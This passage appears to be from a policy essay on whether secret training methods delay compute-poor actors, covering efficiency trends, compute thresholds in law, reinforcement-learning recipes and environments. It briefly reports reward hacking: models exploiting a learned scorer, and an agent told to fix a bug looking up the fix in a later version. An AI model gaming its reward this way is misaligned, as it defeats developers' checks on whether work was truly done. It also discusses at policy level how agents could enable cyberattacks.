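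Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for big models, which can learn from mediocre text and need far more text overall. They tested only ways of choosing pages from the public web, and the supply of those pages is finite. Leading developers also pay experts to write training material and use existing models to generate more. Nobody outside these companies has measured how much this helps, but their spending on data, which Ho puts in the billions of dollars, suggests they find it valuable.

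A more practical comparison gives a similarly modest rate. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, while the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, roughly breaks down this 600-fold fall: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips, and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they cut it 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, though, so this comparison would miss any gains that appear only in larger models.

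People inside the companies report faster progress. The same essay quotes Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency improves about 4× a year. He described frequent gains of around 1.2×, occasional ones of 2× and rare ones of 10×. The essay objects that seven years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 16,000, and suggests that Amodei is counting some hardware improvements twice. That may be right, but Amodei can see Anthropic's unpublished methods. Public experiments can test only published methods, so they probably miss some of the gains that matter most for a discussion of secrets.

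If better data explains a large share of the progress, some of a developer's efficiency comes from its datasets rather than from algorithmic secrets. A thief could train on a stolen dataset without learning how the developer made it.

### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, it will take 10^26/g^t FLOP after t years. California's law applies only above 10^26 FLOP. The compute needed reaches 10^24 FLOP when t = ln 100 / ln g.

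The cost of training a dangerous model falls a little faster than the compute it needs, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3× a year. The last column of the table combines this with the efficiency gain.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years until the cost in dollars falls a hundredfold |
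|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 20× | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50× | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The 10× and 20× rows best fit a capable follower who can train on the leaders' outputs, and a capability that popular tests measure well. For an actor without those outputs, 2× or 3× seems more plausible, because the small-scale experiments found only small gains. None of the studies measured a dangerous capability directly, so any of these rates could be wrong for a particular weapon or type of attack.

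Even the slower rates would make a fixed compute threshold out of date within several years. A rule that covers only training runs above 10^26 FLOP would miss equally capable models once somebody can train them with 10^24 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start.

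Efficiency could improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli modelled whether AI's contribution to its own development could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions against reading that share as a probability. The simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments. If large gains appear only in large training runs, a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers too. Data selection may be easier to automate, since a system can try one collection after another and keep whichever produces the best model.

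The direct estimates of catch-up follow the known model that used the least compute at each date. The years in the table therefore apply to someone whose methods are as good as those used to build that model. Anyone else has to wait until those methods leak or they find equivalents.

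## Whether secret efficiency gains keep compute-poor actors out

Compute-poor actors rarely get the leaders' best methods as soon as the leaders do. If part of each year's efficiency gain stays secret, compute-poor actors have to wait longer before a dangerous capability comes within their budget. The extra wait could be a few weeks or several years, depending mostly on how long each method stays secret.

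### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of who benefits when training gets cheaper. They treat an AI model's performance, p, as a function of the money invested in training compute, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips do, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms.

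Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest investors reach levels nobody has reached before.

Suppose a dangerous capability, X, appears above some level of performance. A large investor reaches that level first, a smaller company follows, and eventually an individual can afford to reach it too. By the time the smaller company has X, the large investor may have a more dangerous capability, Y. Capabilities therefore spread without the leaders losing their lead. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leaders have little left to gain and everyone else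 catches up.

In the basic model, everyone gets each improvement at the same time. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption because leading developers have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The holder of a secret improvement benefits from both effects, while others benefit from neither until the method leaks, they find it themselves, or they hire someone who knows it. Secrecy can therefore delay the spread of X, but not its first appearance at a leading company.

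### How much delay a secret buys

Suppose again that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that the compute needed falls tenfold a year for anyone with the leaders' methods. A follower who can use only 10^24 FLOP and learns every method immediately has to wait two years to train such a model.

Now suppose half of the gain, measured logarithmically, comes from methods that stay secret for good. The compute the follower needs then falls by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2, each year, so the hundredfold fall takes four years.

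If the secret methods instead leak six months after the leaders start using them, the follower gets half of the gain at once and the other half six months late. After t years, the compute the follower needs has fallen by this many powers of ten:

0.5t + 0.5(t − 0.5) = t − 0.25

A hundredfold fall is two powers of ten, so the follower waits 2.25 years. Keeping half of the gain secret for six months accounts for three months of that wait.

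More generally, the delay is the secret share of the gain multiplied by the time each method stays secret. The rate of progress drops out of the calculation. At 3× a year the follower waits 4.2 years without any secrecy, and the six-month secret still adds three months. (The rule breaks down once methods stay secret for longer than the whole wait. In the tenfold example, four years of secrecy is as good as permanent secrecy.)

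The length of secrecy matters much more than its existence. A company that already hides half of its gains for six months would add about six weeks to the follower's wait by hiding three quarters of them instead, and nine months by keeping the original half secret for two years.

Chips can keep getting cheaper even if algorithms stay secret permanently. If the computing a follower needs falls a hundredfold in four years, and computing per dollar improves 1.3× a year, the follower's cost in dollars falls a hundredfold in about 3.3 years.

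Half is a guess, but some evidence makes it plausible. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They used scores on a broad knowledge test to separate the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, and developer-specific advantages. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell about 50-fold, with shared progress and developer-specific advantages contributing about equally.

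However, a developer's advantage can also come from its datasets, its engineers or a stronger model to learn from, so secret methods probably account for only part of the developer-specific half. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, and for some closed models it relies on outsiders' estimates of training compute.

Mertens and colleagues got a very different result for the best models of each period, where compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Secret methods therefore seem to have less effect on who leads than on how much compute others need to reproduce the leaders' earlier results. Having a company's methods also doesn't guarantee using them well. Within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for release date.

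### What a follower could rediscover

A follower may not need a leak to obtain secret efficiency gains. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

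Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had roughly a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that became the industry standard several years later. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware, since testing a method for spreading training across many chips requires many chips.

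Barnett calculated how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits on compute. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2. Many universities could provide that much compute, so a shortage of chips alone would not stop a compute-poor state from discovering many such innovations itself.

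If the follower in the earlier example promptly rediscovered half the permanently secret gain, its wait would fall from four years to 2.7. But half the innovations may not bring half the gain, and the catalogue does not measure how much each one contributed. It also leaves out failed experiments and the work of confirming that a method still helps at full scale. Researchers short of compute would presumably use it more carefully, which would partly offset these omissions.

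The catalogue also can't show how hard the ideas were to think of. Eight chips are enough to test the transformer once somebody has proposed it. A state with good researchers might come up with such ideas on its own, especially if it knew a competitor had found something, but a criminal gang almost certainly would not.

Rediscovery may also be getting harder. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew about 2.5× a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, as many operations as the follower in the example can use for its entire training run. The catalogue covers only published pre-training methods, so it may be a poor guide to the methods the closed companies now have.

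Scale-dependent improvements barely show in small runs, so secrecy about them mainly holds back large rivals.

### Whether small budgets catch up anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones, however much the leaders spend. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6× more each year. Each year, both get 1.4× more computing per dollar and 2.8× better algorithms. They train on the same kind of text, and their loss falls towards the same floor, with the part above the floor proportional to C^−0.155, where C is effective compute. The gap between them is:

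ΔL = A × C_small^−0.155 − A × C_large^−0.155

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. It widens at first because the large developer moves down the curve faster. With these numbers, it peaks a little over three years after the start, then narrows as the large developer runs into diminishing returns.

Secrecy undermines the assumption that both developers get the same algorithmic progress. If half of that progress, in logarithmic terms, never reaches the small developer, then under the same equation the gap peaks at about four years and the peak is two thirds larger, but the gap still closes eventually. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, confirms that the argument holds in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

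The follow-up also shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. Scores with a maximum have to converge, since the leaders can't go past 100%, but measures without a maximum may never converge. If a model fails each step of a task independently with probability ε, the longest task it can finish half the time is roughly 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that fails 1% of steps and about 138 for one that fails 0.5%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can work unattended for twice as long.

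Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument applies to models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, which can learn things that aren't in human text. They also note that in a contest, a small difference in ability can decide who wins.

A more basic objection for catastrophic risk is that a dangerous capability may require an absolute level of performance, which can be far above what a small budget buys even while the gap in loss is shrinking. The *Meek Models* calculation assumes that a dollar buys 10^17 operations. If reaching the dangerous level takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, $1,000 buys only a millionth of what is needed. The table applies the same yearly improvements in hardware and algorithms to three fixed budgets.

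| Training budget | Years to reach the level with no secrecy | Half of algorithmic gains leak after six months | Half of algorithmic gains stay secret for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| $1 million | 5.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| $1,000 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 16.2 |

Secrets that leak after six months add about two months to an actor's wait, whatever its budget. Permanent secrecy adds one year for an actor with $100 million and six years for an actor with $1,000. It therefore most delays the poorest actors, who already had the longest wait.

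The leaders' continuing progress can also be less reassuring when a harm requires only a threshold level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through the main steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. Once a cheap model can do this reliably, most of the harm is possible, and it doesn't help much that better models exist. Cyberattacks are partly different because the outcome depends on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's.

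### Whether cheaper training leads to more spending

The pessimistic view is that compute-poor actors will be able to afford powerful AI unless governments intervene, because training costs keep falling and finished software costs almost nothing to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controlling compute would no longer work.

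A common reply is that efficiency makes the leaders spend more, so they stay far ahead. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, a researcher at Epoch AI examined the popular claim that such efficient training would reduce demand for chips. Some commentators had countered, citing the Jevons paradox, that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. The researcher pointed out that this often doesn't happen, as with fuel-efficient cars. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers switch to AI from other things when it gets cheaper. If this is above one, cheaper AI raises the share of the economy's spending that goes to AI.

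The evidence so far suggests that better algorithms lead to more spending on AI compute, since that spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This might not last. Spending on computers in general grew to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 and then shrank relative to the economy. According to the essay, AI should escape that pattern if it can replace a lot of human labour.

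Who benefits also depends on the type of improvement. Distillation mostly produces an access effect, meaning that more actors can reach a given level of capability. The main design changes in DeepSeek-V3 should also improve the largest models, which gives leading developers a reason to train bigger ones.

Higher spending by the leaders does not make an existing dangerous capability more expensive for others. It keeps the leaders ahead, which may help with defence, but it probably brings new dangerous capabilities sooner. Cheaper training could also draw in states and firms that would not have paid the earlier price.

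### What falling requirements do to compute thresholds in law

Several laws impose special duties on AI developers based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, and companies had until August 2026 to comply, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). California's law applies above 10^26 FLOP. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act uses the same threshold, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains, but does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

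If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, developers with the same methods could reproduce it with less than 10^26 FLOP after about four months if efficiency improves 10× a year, or eight months if it improves 3× a year. Reproducing it below the European threshold would take 1.3 years at the faster rate and 2.7 years at the slower one.

At the same time, growing budgets push more ordinary models over a fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months. The European Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but had not committed to changing it. Raising it would spare developers of ordinary models from the regulation, but dangerous models trained efficiently would be more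 likely to fall below it.

New York's legislators initially tried to regulate cheap copies. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version of the law also covered certain smaller models with similar capabilities if their compute cost more than $5 million. In March 2026, the governor signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

Regulators can only set a compute threshold based on the training methods they know about. A company with a secret fourfold efficiency gain could train with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, stay below both American thresholds, and get a model as good as one that would take everyone else 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Secrecy may therefore keep compute-poor actors from building such models below the threshold while making it easier for a leader to do so. Requiring companies to report efficiency gains confidentially to a regulator would reduce this problem without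 making the methods public.

Developers can also stay below a training threshold by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of threshold rules, found none that imposes duties based on compute used this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair for a rule meant to keep a known capability from spreading, but it seems too harsh for one meant to identify today's largest developers, who will probably still encounter new dangers first.

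Even a threshold that falls over time may not be enough to hold back AI development. Barnett thinks a delay of more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research itself. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

### Whom secrecy could hold back

Efficiency secrets most hold back compute-poor states and firms that have competent engineers. These actors can train models, but lack the compute to train a dangerous one without better methods. If half of the efficiency gain is secret and each method stays secret for one to two years, they wait an extra six to twelve months. The delay would reach several years only if developers kept a large share of their methods secret for most of the wait and these actors' own researchers found few of them. Given Barnett's catalogue, that is unlikely for pre-training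 methods like those published so far, but it may be more realistic for methods that take thousands of chips to develop.

A rival that already has chips and researchers on the leaders' scale would lose less time. It can test ideas that take a lot of compute, hire people who know the answers, and make up for a missing method with a larger training run. Losing access to a fourfold efficiency gain would still set it back, but wouldn't put a capability out of its reach.

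Efficiency secrets hold back small groups only indirectly, by delaying the developers whose published models those groups rely on. Once somebody has published the weights of a dangerous model, the cost of training it no longer keeps small groups from using it.

This reasoning doesn't apply to some specialised models, because they never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That much compute costs about $1,000 at the price assumed in *Meek Models*. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. The obstacles to building such a tool are data and expertise, so keeping efficiency gains secret would hold back hardly anyone.

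## Reinforcement-learning recipes for reasoning and long-horizon agents

A developer with a good reinforcement-learning recipe can start from an open-weight model, and reinforcement learning has also taken little compute compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement-learning compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Leading developers have since used much more compute for this stage, and OpenAI's use rose more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

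These recipes may warrant protection mainly because of what long-horizon agents could do. An autonomous cyberattack, for example, requires an agent to find a way into a network, map it and adapt when something fails, perhaps over hundreds of steps. Developers use reinforcement learning to make agents more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes. An agent that fails half as often at each step can finish tasks with about twice as many steps.

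Automated AI research, which could speed up efficiency gains, also requires long sequences of tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Someone who obtained a recipe for capable research agents could use the agents to look for other algorithmic secrets.

### How the recipe works

The developer starts with a base model that can already solve some of the tasks. DeepSeek used V3-Base, whose weights are public. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The model could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. A recipe that works on one base model may improve a weaker one much less.

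The next component is a set of tasks that a computer can score. DeepSeek used roughly 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A mathematical answer scored 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 otherwise, while a program had to pass a set of tests. When DeepSeek lacked tests for a programming problem, it had an older model write programs that generated them. It then kept the tests that correct solutions passed and that exposed errors in wrong ones.

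For these problems DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the scorer, because models learn to exploit a scorer's flaws, which is called reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained against a network that rated helpfulness, the ratings kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

The model then attempts each problem many times, and the developer adjusts it towards the better attempts. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If the model makes G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is:

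A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the others less likely, and it limits the size of each update. If all four attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

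Published work covers this step in detail. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, notes that the advantages depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by three instead of four in that calculation would make the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts get the same result. Leaving out the division removes this bias but gives less weight to hard problems that the model has just begun to solve. Three versions of this normalisation performed about equally well in a comparison by Khatri and colleagues.

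GRPO is not essential either. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need the second network. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, carefully tuned PPO performed almost as well as GRPO.

An obscure engineering fix can matter more than the choice of formula. Developers usually generate attempts with one piece of software and train on them with another. The two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which distorts the training updates. The Chinese developer MiniMax published a remedy that uses more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, this raised the success rate at which training was projected to level off from 52% to 61%. It made little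 difference to the same model once they had improved the rest of the recipe, so someone who stole only a fix like this might gain a lot or almost nothing, depending on the rest of their recipe.

To train long-horizon agents, developers replace the written problems with RL environments. An environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug to fix, or an imitation of a spreadsheet program. The agent acts through tools, sees the results and continues, often receiving a score only at the end.

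Longer tasks put a heavy load on the training infrastructure. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt took an hour, 10,000 simulated computers would take 22 days to run them all. An agent developer would try to use fewer attempts, but still has to run thousands of environments at once and keep expensive chips busy while slow attempts finish. One published solution is to keep generating attempts while training continues, and to update the model's weights midway through generation. Khatri and colleagues found that this reached about the same final performance with less compute.

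Developers are much less open about which tasks they use, in what proportions, and how they stop agents from cheating. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026, gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups. Several wanted tasks on which the model already succeeded at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. When describing a good environment, they most often mentioned resistance to reward hacking. An agent told to fix a bug might look up the fix in a later version of the project. Preventing such tricks takes many rounds of testing, and a developer who knew a competitor's list of them could skip some of that work.

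### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that performance rose smoothly with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training tasks or the amount of compute. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour.

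*o1 a technical primer*, an outside attempt to explain the model, relays the observation that readers, including competitors, could still reconstruct quite a lot of the method from OpenAI's announcement. One explanation it covers is that o1 used no separate search algorithm and had learned through reinforcement learning to explore possibilities within its chain of thought.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a method of this kind works. It made R1-Zero by applying GRPO to V3-Base without first showing the model any worked solutions. DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the model to reason and then answer, and rewarded only the correctness and format of the result. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the final score to 86.7%.

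The model's answers also grew longer without any reward for length. As the model learned to go back over its work, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not taught it to recheck its work, although the base model's training data contained many examples of reasoning.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To fix this, DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning. It next collected about 800,000 good answers for further training and ran reinforcement learning again, this time also on general requests. It compared R1 with V3 and with OpenAI's December version of o1, using OpenAI's reported scores for o1.

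| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |

A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the training cost. Training R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing the data took 147,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes pre-training V3 and the trial runs on a smaller model. But V3's weights were public, so another developer could apply the published method to the same starting model.

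Secrecy about the method therefore delayed DeepSeek by at most about four months after the announcement, and perhaps by much less, since DeepSeek had already developed GRPO for an earlier mathematical model and may have been working on reasoning before it heard of o1. Hiding o1's reasoning prevented competitors from training on it directly, but DeepSeek's simple design worked without it.

The episode suggests that secrecy protects a reasoning method best before anyone outside knows that it works. Once OpenAI had announced the result, the general approach, and the benefit of more compute, competent researchers had only a modest number of ideas left to try. To delay others longer, a company would have had to say less about the product or hold it back, at a large commercial cost. One case can't establish how long other methods would stay secret, particularly methods that need more than a set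 of problems with known answers.

### How gains grow with compute

A developer also needs to know which recipes keep improving in large runs. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics. They fitted the share of unseen problems that the model solved, R, to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

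R_0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's own recipe, the model makes 50% of the gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. After that, more compute adds very little unless the developer raises the ceiling.

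Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Their recipe combined existing methods and had a ceiling of 61%, higher than those of the published recipes they tested from DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. Some methods that did well in short runs fell behind in long ones. Larger batches of problems and longer answers, for example, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

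Knowledge of which methods hold up at scale is a valuable secret because a developer may need thousands of GPU-hours to discover it but can state it in a sentence. Publication has made this knowledge less valuable for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues released their curve-fitting code, so other developers can now reject a poor method before starting a full run.

Public understanding of agent training is weaker. Khatri and colleagues left agents for future work. A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested their curve alongside a simpler one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both gave reliable forecasts in mathematics for up to about twice the compute already used, but the forecasts for coding and planning were more erratic. Leading companies have probably learned more from their own agent runs. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*,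 Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin and suggests that developers have probably made reinforcement learning substantially more efficient since o1 and o3.

### Whether recipes for agents have spread as fast

R1 was a poor agent. It couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and it scored only 7 percentage points higher than V3 at fixing real software. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they took so long to evaluate. It expected to add tool use in the next version, since building a suitable environment was "not hard".

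Others found agent training harder than that remark suggests. The founder of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tended to prefer training on examples of successful work, because large-scale reinforcement learning was difficult to set up. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert wrote that open-model developers generally lacked post-training recipes of frontier quality, especially for specialised work that academic benchmarks don't cover. He also thought distillation was becoming less useful, because models now learn more from their own experience and less from a stronger teacher. But he expected open models to stay close to the frontier in coding, where public code and automatic tests are plentiful. This exception matters because a good coding agent already has many of the skills needed for hacking.

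By July 2026, at least one open-weight developer had produced a strong agent. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) reviews the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 20 of them on coding or agent tasks. K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Both American models had come out less than two months earlier. According to scaling01, agents took off with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. By that dating, an open-weight developer took at most eight months to match the early leaders on these tests, compared with four months from o1 to R1.

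The comparison is crude because Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and K3 was several months behind on a broader index. scaling01 also suggests that distillation and training aimed at visible tests may explain some of the apparent progress, so similar scores don't prove that Moonshot had found the same recipe. Still, such scores would be unlikely if secrecy kept well-funded followers years behind on long-horizon agents. Recipes for agents have probably spread more slowly than the basic reasoning recipe, but the difference seems to be months. A poorer actor might take much longer to reproduce such a recipe, but it can use K3's published weights without reproducing the recipe.

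### Environments and infrastructure as the scarce part

If the basic algorithm is public, the environments and the systems that run them may be the scarce part. According to Barber and Denain, one task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. At those prices, a set of tasks as large as the one behind R1's reasoning would cost $16 million to $160 million, at least 50 times the reported cost of R1's training. DeepSeek could use existing exam questions and programming contests, but there is no comparable stock of realistic office work or long research projects.

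Cheap tasks can also waste money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* forecast that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars of compute on each task, so a badly made one would waste more than it saved. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in that conclusion, but the people Barber and Denain consulted also struggled to make more tasks without losing quality. Finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. An employee can't pass on thousands of well-tested tasks in a conversation, as they could a new formula.

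But a competitor can often buy environments. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies selling them, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites at about $20,000 each. Suppliers may sell the same environment to several developers unless one pays for exclusive use, which costs four to five times as much. Suppliers are also a target for thieves. Mercor, the data supplier that hackers broke into in 2026, now sells environments too.

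Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Most firms could not afford a billion dollars, but many states could afford tens of millions. A state interested only in hacking would also need a much narrower range of tasks than a company building a general assistant, and coding tasks are among the most plentiful.

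Public alternatives are improving too. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a founder of the start-up Prime Intellect describes the company's effort to offer outsiders the kind of training software, environments and isolated computers that large developers keep to themselves. Models can also help build environments, as DeepSeek's older model did by writing tests.

The argument about the cost of environments therefore applies best to small groups and poorly funded firms, and only weakly to a determined state. It also partly changes what a company should guard. A collection of tasks is closer to a dataset than to an algorithmic secret, but the methods for scoring the tasks, mixing them and detecting cheating are secrets, and an employee can remember many of them.

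Environments for automated AI research may be the hardest to obtain. Barber and Denain report that developers build some environments in-house because they want to keep their training priorities confidential and because they have the necessary expertise in fields such as AI research. Public versions exist, including contests to train a small model as quickly as possible, but a leading company can also build tasks from its own unpublished experiments. Someone who stole those tasks could use them to train research agents and would also learn some of the company's other secrets from the reference solutions.

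## Elicitation techniques that raise what an existing model can do

Elicitation techniques draw more capability out of an existing model. They require much less than a reinforcement-learning recipe, for which a developer needs chips, tasks and engineers. Many work with a paying customer's ordinary access, and nearly all work with an open-weight model on rented hardware. Some open-weight models run on consumer graphics chips. According to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models of that size match the performance of leading models within a year.

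A small group could use an elicitation secret directly. The secret may also be very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a new prompt format.

### The main families of technique

Prompting changes the text the model receives. The user might include a few solved problems or ask the model to write out its steps.

Tools let a model do things it does badly or can't do with text alone, such as exact arithmetic, web searches and running code. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that connects it to these tools, stores its notes and divides a long task into parts.

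Extra computation per answer usually means longer reasoning or repeated revision. ARC Prize (2025) documented several "refinement loops" in its review of that year's contest for reasoning systems. These loops improve a draft answer over many rounds, and their inventors have made several of them open source.

Another approach is to make many attempts and choose the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but it may take days to find out that a laboratory procedure has failed.

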